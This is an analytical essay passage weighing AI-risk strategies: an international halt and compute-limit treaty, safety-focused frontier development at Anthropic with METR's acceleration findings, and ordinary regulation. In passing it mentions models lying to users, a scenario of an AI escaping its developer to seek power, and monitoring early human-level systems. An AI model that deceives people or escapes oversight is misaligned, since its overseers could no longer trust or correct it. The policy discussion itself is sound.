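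In MIRI's view, Light-Touch is roughly the world of April 2026. Companies make the main decisions, and governments help with security or impose modest rules. Light-Touch therefore covers both ordinary regulation and most safety-focused participation. Barnett and Scher can imagine it ending well if one side gains a decisive lead, if defensive technology protects everyone, or if the United States and China raise their AI capabilities slowly while monitoring each other. But they think each of these outcomes requires alignment to be fairly easy, and they doubt defences could keep up with biological weapons, which are much easier to make than to stop.

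Under Threat of Sabotage, countries keep AI weak by threatening to attack one another's projects. Security at each project must be tight enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but loose enough for a rival government to see what is going on and interfere. Barnett and Scher are unsure whether this arrangement would be stable.

That leaves a halt, the only trajectory Barnett and Scher find acceptable. However, their table makes it look better than it is, because they rate the danger of a halt that countries have already achieved and list "difficult to implement" separately as a drawback. By the general rule in the previous section, a halt with a 5% chance of happening should get credit for only a twentieth of the risk it would remove. Barnett and Scher say they considered how likely each trajectory was when deciding where to concentrate their work, but they don't give numbers. Their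 low rating for the risk of war is also generous, because someone would have to stop the countries that refuse to join.

### The off switch, the draft treaty and the bill

Barnett and Scher ask governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring technology that would make it possible to halt AI. They do not ask for an immediate halt, because they see too little political will for one. An emergency, such as an AI system escaping from its developer and trying to gain power, might lead governments to use the switch. Governments would deal with the emergency first, then pause development for months or years while they set up a moratorium that could last for decades. They would lift the moratorium once people had good reason to think that further development would not cause a catastrophe.

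A person can support the off switch without accepting MIRI's estimate. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, wants the country to keep its options open on the way to superintelligence. RAND recommends, among other things, building technology to verify possible agreements. Its stated aims include American geopolitical advantage, which is very different from MIRI's aims, but the off switch would need some of the same equipment.

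Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead the halt and try to bring in every other country. The treaty would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which took about four times as much computation to train.

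To enforce these limits, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, and inspectors would interview scientists to check that they complied. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions first and then, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

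The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is a domestic counterpart. It would permanently ban the development of superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The act would also require the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

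The bill's definitions are broad. Superintelligence includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which might well describe some systems already in use. The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If Scher and colleagues are right that models already lie to their users, this ban could also cover existing products. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

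By MIRI's reasoning, a pause in one country would achieve little on its own. But Barnett and Scher think a US pause could buy time to negotiate, and that the sacrifice involved would show other governments that the United States was serious.

### Whether a halt would last

Scott Alexander takes the danger of AI very seriously but still thinks an indefinite halt is a mistake. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander 2026) presents the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to develop AI slowly under joint control. (The project also has a shutdown variant, Plan S.) Alexander argues that any such agreement will eventually fail, so the two countries need to get what they want out of it within a decade or two.

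The simplest reason is that treaties lapse. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but Russia and the United States let the last of them expire in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, by Alexander's count. Barnett and Scher cite more encouraging precedents, the treaties that banned biological weapons and phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They admit the comparison is imperfect, since AI will be extremely useful, economically and militarily, up to the point where countries must stop.

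Cheating is also a problem. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. It calculates that a government secretly using the other 1.5% to develop a military AI would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Cheating is therefore a much greater threat to an agreement meant to last fifty years than to one meant to last ten.

The hardest problem is that training gets cheaper. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take

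10²⁴ / 3ⁿ

operations after n years. It would drop below 10²², where the treaty requires no approval at all, in a little over four years. After ten years it would need about 59,000 times less computation than at the start. As Alexander points out, once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, no inspector can find every machine that matters.

Scher and colleagues agree, which is why they want to ban the research as well as the training. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could keep track of them. But they also cite an estimate that one discovery, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven. If a few people made a discovery like that in secret, they could undo years of enforcement.

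A ban on research also raises the fear of a police state. Alexander thinks that stopping technical progress completely might require measures that look authoritarian. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave control of superintelligence with perhaps one to ten people. They propose to limit abuse by defining the powers a ban would create narrowly and dividing them among countries. That might work, but it would be hard to maintain for decades. Barnett and Scher themselves rate the danger of lock-in under a halt as medium.

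The durability objection is strongest against people with the highest risk estimates. They see a halt as necessary because they believe alignment is extremely hard, but the harder alignment is, the less likely it is that any halt will last long enough. An agreement that lasts fifteen years is enough if alignment needs ten years of careful work, but if alignment needs fifty, the agreement only postpones the catastrophe.

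Halt advocates argue that a halt could be worthwhile even if it is temporary. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty might not last long enough, and that leaders may one day have to choose between letting a secret project win and resuming development themselves. But they think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. Barnett and Scher also suggest using the time to look for safer kinds of AI or ways to improve human intelligence, either of which could make the remaining problem easier. Fifteen more years of life for everyone would also be worth having, even if the problem remained unsolved.

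### Whether it would restrain only the cautious

A halt could make things worse if only the people already worried about AI obeyed it. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Halt advocates agree that a partial halt could backfire, and this is one of their reasons for saying a halt must be global. Their critics conclude instead that nobody should stop yet.

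Leaders of AI companies often take a middle position. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms, as Sen. Bernie Sanders's office noted in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. This conditional support won't lead to a pause if everyone waits for the others to stop first.

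Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a way to break the deadlock. One leading company would stop its frontier training runs, define the pause to suit its own organisation, and move the affected staff to alignment research and products. If its rivals did not follow, it would resume training. Irving was answering Alexander's essay attacking unilateral pauses, and he accuses Alexander of arguing against a version that does not let the company resume if its rivals keep training.

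Under Irving's plan, if the pause fails, the company loses only some of its lead. The company would still have to decide whether its rivals had stopped, and the evidence might be ambiguous. The American bill has no comparable exit. Its pause lasts until the new department has written its rules, and its ban on superintelligence is permanent, whatever other countries do.

Some halt advocates think that waiting for better conditions is the greater danger. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act before another warning shot. Scher and colleagues also favor acting soon, because a treaty can still focus on training. Once someone has built a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments would have to monitor how people use chips everywhere, which is far more intrusive.

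### How high the estimate has to be

Scher and colleagues say their case for a halt does not depend on MIRI's own very high estimate of the risk. They repeatedly call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

Supporters of the American bill also seem to disagree about the odds of catastrophe. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill and thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it too, but he said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games, which does not imply a high estimate. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance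 for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between the American and Chinese presidents, so his reservations do not seem to come from thinking the risk is small.

The main reason to require a high risk estimate before agreeing to a halt is that a halt would give up benefits from AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up some of them, but say that people could keep using existing models and developers could still make specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Barnett and Scher would also allow narrow AI for biology and medicine. These exceptions would preserve some of the benefits, though probably not the largest ones. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave the world exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might help with, such as nuclear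 war and engineered pandemics. He thinks these dangers matter much less than the risk from AI over five years, but would eventually outweigh it if the delay lasted decades.

Bostrom's comparison of the lives saved by a halt with the lives lost to delay shows roughly how much the risk estimate matters. For example, on the same assumptions, with a halt that removed the whole risk, the lives lost would exceed the lives saved after about 13 years if the risk was 10%, 33 years if it was 25%, and more than a century if it was 90%. A 10% risk would therefore justify a ten-year halt, but a fifty-year halt would require a risk of nearly 40%. People who give much weight to future generations could accept a far longer halt at 10%.

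Even if a 10% risk is unacceptable, a halt may not be the best way to reduce it. Nuclear regulators usually make reactors safer by imposing engineering standards rather than by closing every reactor. Scher and colleagues reject that approach for AI because, they argue, nobody knows how to align an advanced system. So their argument at 10% still relies on the premise that careful development cannot succeed in time. Someone who puts the risk at 10% because they think alignment is hard but achievable has no reason to accept that premise. Like Alice in the three-world model, that person may expect careful development to remove more of the risk than an attempted halt would.

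## The case for safety-focused work at the frontier under moderate risk

People who think alignment is hard but achievable often conclude that a company that worries about safety does more good by building frontier AI than by leaving it to companies that worry less. They argue that somebody will probably build powerful AI even if one developer abstains, and that making it safe will take serious research, much of which requires frontier models. A developer that has those models, they add, can also influence its rivals and the law.

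*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a recent version of the argument. Amodei wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic looked for a middle way, in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals begin to compete with it on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

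In his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks some people are fundamentally mistaken in imagining that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his conclusion that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

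In the three-world model, this is roughly true of the middle world but false of the hard one, where developing AI carefully makes no difference. Someone unsure which world we are in can agree with everything Amodei says about safeguards and still doubt that they will make the risk very small.

*The Checklist* (2024), an essay by the leader of a safety research group at Anthropic, explains how a company might solve such a hard problem in the time available. The company has to align the first human-level systems only well enough, and monitor them closely enough, to get useful research out of them. Those systems then do most of the remaining safety work. (MIRI's researchers call this plan an irresponsible gamble.) A company that falls behind loses most of its chance to contribute, so the essay ranks staying close to the frontier as "perhaps our top priority" in the early period, subject to safety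 constraints that could be very demanding.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had made a similar case in 2023 for what he called "successful-but-careful AI projects". He disclosed a conflict of interest, since his wife was Anthropic's president and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Karnofsky thought a company that was moderately competitive, and much more worried about alignment than its peers, could earn money to spend on safety and develop security practices for others to copy. Its staff could later take their experience into government or other companies. With a lead of several months, the company could also use early human-level systems to do a huge amount of safety research. But he called this the trickiest of the measures he favoured and the one with the greatest potential for harm, because an AI company can do almost unlimited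 damage and outsiders can't easily tell whether its leaders will do so.

### The difference one developer makes

The argument depends on how much the risk changes because the developer takes part:

net effect = risk removed by its research and influence − risk added by faster competition

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one more safety-minded company raises the chance that frontier developers in general are careful from one in three to one in two. Alice expects such care to remove 18 points of risk, so the company removes 3 points. Suppose the company also speeds up the whole field, and each month of lost preparation adds half a point. By Alice's estimates, the company does more good than harm if it brings powerful AI forward by less than six months.

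Ben believes that developing AI carefully does nothing to reduce the risk, so he sees only the harm the company does. If a faster race cuts the chance of a successful halt from 20% to 15%, the company adds 1.5 percentage points (5% of his 30%) to the risk he faces.

The harm done by joining depends heavily on whether others would build AI just as fast anyway. Karnofsky argued that they would, because most of the people pushing AI forward didn't care about the danger and wouldn't slow down because a few worried people stayed out. That was a good argument in 2023, but it is weaker now that the heads of leading companies say they would slow down if others did. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026) criticises belief in inevitable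 doom as false and self-fulfilling. Belief in an inevitable race can also be self-fulfilling if every developer treats it as a reason to keep going.

It is also hard for a careful company to gain influence without speeding up AI development. A small company far behind the frontier adds little speed, but others have little reason to copy it. A company in the lead has plenty of influence, but it also sets the pace its rivals try to match. As a solution, Karnofsky suggested that the careful company release nothing more advanced than its rivals had already released, which he thought it could do while still making large profits.

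Anthropic did something like this at first. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only when the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. It also generally did not publish its research on improving capabilities. By September 2026, as Karpf points out, Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karnofsky's reason for expecting a careful company to speed up AI development only a little no longer fits Anthropic, the company most people would name as his example.

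### Whether safety researchers have to build the models

Anthropic argues for working on frontier models partly because it worries that the worst problems will appear only in them. Some safety methods also work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge their answers. Researchers also need to learn how each method's performance changes as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expects that if large models are very dangerous, only work on them could produce compelling evidence of the danger.

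These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons for them to build the models. The participation argument depends on the premise that other companies are building them anyway. In principle, researchers could study those companies' models, but getting access is difficult.

Anthropic's partial reply is that research isn't enough. Somebody also has to run an organisation that can put new safety methods into real products quickly, which an outside laboratory can't do. Companies also have little obligation to admit outsiders, so it helps if one of them wants to. But this means the case for participation depends partly on the law being weak. Amodei now wants rules that would place evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. If governments adopted such rules, safety researchers would have less need for a frontier company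 of their own.

### How fast the frontier is moving

The best public evidence on speed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR 2026), published on November 5 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic let METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, work at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models.

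METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This was based mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

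A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026). Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving roughly two to three times as fast to account for the overall change. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power is fixed, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times:

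increase in effective labour ≈ (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9

New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on a speedup of about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and she thinks the pace already crosses the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

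METR measured how fast Anthropic is moving, not how much slower the industry would be without it, so its assessment can't provide the second term in the net-effect formula. If rivals can speed up their own research in the same way, Anthropic's departure might change little. But the finding does make time more valuable. If AI doubles the speed of both safety and capabilities research, each new model gets as much safety work as before, but governments have half as long to respond to it.

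It is probably optimistic, too, to assume that AI will speed up safety and capabilities research equally. METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, but it is often hard to tell whether alignment research has succeeded. If AI helps more with work that is easier to check, capabilities will get further ahead of safety.

The assessment is also evidence of a gap in Karnofsky's plan. Holding a model back may reduce the pressure on rivals, but the company can still use it to build the next one faster. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford noted, in a comment reproduced in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026), that the acceleration is visible only when METR counts Anthropic's unreleased models. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from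 Anthropic's July models was low, so most of the danger from a faster race lies in later models.

Amodei, the leading defender of building AI carefully, no longer thinks that careful building is enough at the current pace. In September he wrote that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about that summer.

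Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR says it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". By the net-effect test, this is a respectable reason, since describing how Anthropic got faster might help others do the same. But one purpose of working at the frontier was to gather evidence that would convince the world of the danger. When that evidence also shows how to build AI faster, the company can't publish it without adding to the race, and outsiders can't check its judgement about what to withhold. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the full assessment, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company. A confidential review by Congress would remove much of the conflict between sharing the evidence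 and not adding to the race.

### Influence on the law

Anthropic has sometimes used its position to support stricter rules. In June 2026, it asked Congress not to override state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes its disagreement with other big technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Few organisations without a frontier company's income could give that much. A rival group planned to spend $125 million supporting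 lighter regulation.

*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress before Politico published it on October 16. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

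Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the draft had made safety advocates "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, an existing proposal by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release. Hashim wrote that Anthropic had said for years that leading on AI would give it a position in Washington from which to argue for adequate policy, and that it was now using that position to offer lawmakers a bill that could prevent stronger regulation later.

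Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put the company's published framework into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices, and left out some things the company wanted. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but the bar for using it couldn't be so high that nobody ever did. The casualty and damage thresholds came from California law and probably needed another look. He also promised to revise the section on state laws.

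Cimino compared emergency blocking to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, especially if its only source of information from inside the company is an evaluator the company picked. He seems right, because a rule that requires proof of imminent catastrophe is badly suited to a technology whose developers say they may not recognise the danger until late.

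Amodei conceded more in December, in a post on X that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reproduced in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He said Anthropic shouldn't have presented the text as a complete bill, and that its provisions overriding state laws were too broad. He denied that the company had abandoned strict regulation. He said it would support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and powers to delay or block unsafe models. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

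These proposals are much stronger than the October draft, but they are not yet law, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes them as coolly received outside Anthropic. The episode shows that the influence term in the net-effect formula can be negative. If lawmakers treat the most safety-conscious company's bill as the strictest reasonable option, a weak draft from Anthropic does more harm than the same draft from a company with no reputation for caution. A stronger draft could likewise do more good, and critics did at least push Anthropic towards one.

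### Incentives and governance

The software designer and researcher Andy Matuschak anticipated this kind of trouble in his note *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). He complained that Anthropic had said nothing about anybody's incentives. Its founders, funders, employees and former employees, and the organisation itself, would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", he argued, and if Anthropic expected to resist them, it needed to explain how. He also asked why other companies would pay attention to its safety research.

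The same note reproduces a comment by Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. Habryka thought Anthropic's plan relied on its leaders being more careful than everyone else's when AI became dangerous. He said he could judge their character only slightly better than that of the leaders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in a fraud a few months earlier. He thought that without trust in its leaders, Anthropic was just "adding another player to an AI arms race".

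Anthropic's legal structure partly shields it from commercial pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, and its trustees hold no stock in the company. Shareholders who want faster growth therefore can't simply replace the directors with people who will pursue it.

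But incentives can sway the people at the top even if they aren't greedy. If good safety research needs frontier models, and frontier models need vast amounts of money, then almost anything that raises money can count as helping safety. Karnofsky pointed out in 2023 that until AI systems are dangerous enough to cause an existential catastrophe, a company can nearly always argue that it should move as fast as possible now so that it can do good later. A well-meaning trustee with no shares could find that argument persuasive every year. The trust also has no power over rivals, so it can't limit how they respond when Anthropic speeds up.

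Anthropic's safety policy might set a firmer limit, since *The Checklist* describes a commitment to pause if the company can't make a model's risks acceptable. However, the company writes and interprets the policy itself. *The Checklist* also warns that an unnecessary pause would do great harm and damage the company's credibility, so the company has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in favor of continuing.

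Amodei's call for slower progress is some evidence against Matuschak's prediction, because a company that cared only about growth would be unlikely to ask for waiting periods. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule that slows everyone hurts the leader less than it hurts a company trying to catch up. Karpf also argues that even a sincere leader shouldn't be the one to set the pace. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic accepted a rule that made it lose its lead.

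### Building something that might kill everyone

Many people find it outrageous that anyone could put the risk of AI catastrophe at over 10%, as Hubinger does, or 25%, as Amodei does, and keep building AI. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quotes Coxon's warning that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

Participants can reply that 25% is the risk in a world that contains Anthropic, not the risk that Anthropic adds. Its staff are doing something enormously valuable if the risk would be 27% without the company, but something terrible if it would be 23%. This defence is coherent at 25%, and would be at 60%. But with about eight billion people alive, even a tenth of a percentage point comes to eight million expected deaths, and nobody can measure changes in the risk anywhere near that finely. People who use this defence are mostly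 relying on their judgement of the company's leaders and of what its rivals would do.

The evidence since 2023 has made that judgement harder to defend. Anthropic has moved from behind the frontier to the front of it, its progress has accelerated, and its first detailed federal bill disappointed many of the people it might have expected to please. In its favour, Anthropic has done safety research, supported some strict state rules, and given METR access that let outsiders learn something important they could not have learned from public models. Someone who gives a lot of weight to the middle world could still reasonably think the benefits outweigh the harms, but someone who thinks the hard world is more likely has much less reason to.

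Whether taking part in AI development lowers the risk is a separate question from whether it is wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated the difference in 1973 with George, a chemist who needs a job and opposes chemical and biological weapons. George is offered work researching them, and if he refuses, someone keener will take the job and push the research harder. Williams thought the better result didn't settle what George should do, because George's own commitments mattered too. An engineer might likewise accept that Anthropic makes the world safer and still refuse to work there. Karnofsky took the opposite view of his own version of the problem. He agreed that the world would be better if hardly anyone joined AI companies than if many people did, but he thought that wasn't possible, so calling participants part of the problem was no substitute for assessing what they achieved.

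Another objection is that nobody has asked most of the people whom AI puts at risk for their consent, and this remains true even if a company reduces their risk from 27% to 25%. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 25% risk of death if the patient agrees to it. Amodei accepts part of this objection, since he says the public shouldn't trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. But stronger laws would give the public a say only over companies' future actions.

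An employee's choice also differs from the company's, because one person leaving doesn't remove a competitor from the race, and a less worried researcher may take the job. Leaving can still have an effect. According to Gold, the warnings that came with Coxon's resignation made some lawmakers pay attention while senators were preparing an AI safety bill. Coxon had that influence partly because of having worked inside the companies, which is a reason to join one, but used it by resigning. Someone deciding whether to stay has to compare the good they could do in another year at the company with the good they could do by resigning publicly, which they can do only once.

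## The case for ordinary regulation under low risk

People who expect AI to be manageable usually want governments to regulate it like medicines, cars and banks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the main case for this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, and expects it to transform the economy over several decades. It rejects the picture of AI as something like a new species, which people could control only through drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough. It doesn't oppose regulation. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, points out that the paper's argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

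### Why they expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish improvements in AI from their effects on society. Researchers improve a model, companies build products with it, and some people start using them. Organisations then rearrange their work around the technology, which takes longest. When electricity arrived, for example, factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The big gains came about 40 years later, after they had redesigned their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

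Change is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because losing a game does no harm, while self-driving cars needed two decades of cautious testing on real roads.

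Unreliability also holds AI back. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that an AI agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at 70% of its tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any of them. A business can safely hand over tasks only in the first case. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

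If AI spreads slowly, regulators have time to see problems and respond. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that criminals can use AI without the reorganisation that slows its adoption by businesses. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect gradual economic change, but not to expect safety from attacks. To deal with attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, meaning society's ability to limit damage and recover from it.

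### Resilience instead of restriction

Suppose a criminal asks an AI model to write a persuasive email to an office worker. The model can't distinguish this from a marketing request, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss the criminal. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work better, and they work whether or not AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor favor screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling access to dangerous materials.

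Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is software security. Automated tools that anyone can download have been finding software flaws at a superhuman scale for years. They have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. But the transition was rough. Early in the internet's history, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk now.

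The alternative is to restrict who can build or obtain powerful AI, through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and think it is hard to enforce and dangerous. Enforcement is harder than for nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, because the methods for building AI are widely known and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. To preserve the restrictions, a government would have to keep adding to them. It might start by licensing a few companies and end up requiring approval for every new model and limiting where researchers can travel.

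The restrictions could also add to the risk by concentrating AI in a few companies. If thousands of products depend on the same model, a flaw in it exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows. Only the licensed companies' researchers could study the best models closely. A country that had relied on restriction would have little else to protect it if someone stole a model or discovered a much cheaper way to train one.

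These arguments are stronger against licensing than against a global halt. Licensing leaves a few companies with the most powerful AI, whereas a halt stops them from building anything more powerful. MIRI's researchers accept that a halt would instead concentrate power dangerously in the governments and inspectors who enforce it.

Resilience, like a halt, is hard to enforce. Legislators must provide money, agencies must cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and small businesses must improve their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this sort of work, and that emergency action against a few companies is tempting because it is much simpler. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that almost everyone in the debate supports, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. If the expected benefits of a halt are discounted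 to reflect the chance that it never happens, the benefits of resilience should be discounted in the same way.

### What the law requires of developers

Three laws in force in 2026 show what ordinary regulation involves.

| Law | What a developer must do |
|---|---|
| US medical-device law | Generally get clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration before selling AI software that diagnoses or treats patients, with evidence that it is safe and effective for that purpose |
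| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | If it is a large frontier developer, publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and not retaliate against whistleblowers |
| The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 | Document how the model works and summarise its training data; for the most powerful models, also test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |

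Medical-device law fits the normal-technology view most closely. It regulates a use of AI, and it is strict because errors in that use can kill people. A company may need permission to sell a diagnostic tool even if nobody needed permission to train the general-purpose model inside it.

The other two laws apply to the developers of the models. Narayanan and Kapoor generally prefer to regulate uses, but they make an exception for transparency and also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #170*, Illinois legislators went further in 2026 and passed a bill requiring audits of models.

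Neither the California law nor the European one requires government approval before a company trains a more capable model. California requires a company to publish its safety plan and follow it, but largely lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. This is the main practical difference from a halt, and from the stronger rules Amodei now says he supports.

### Three routes to the same policy

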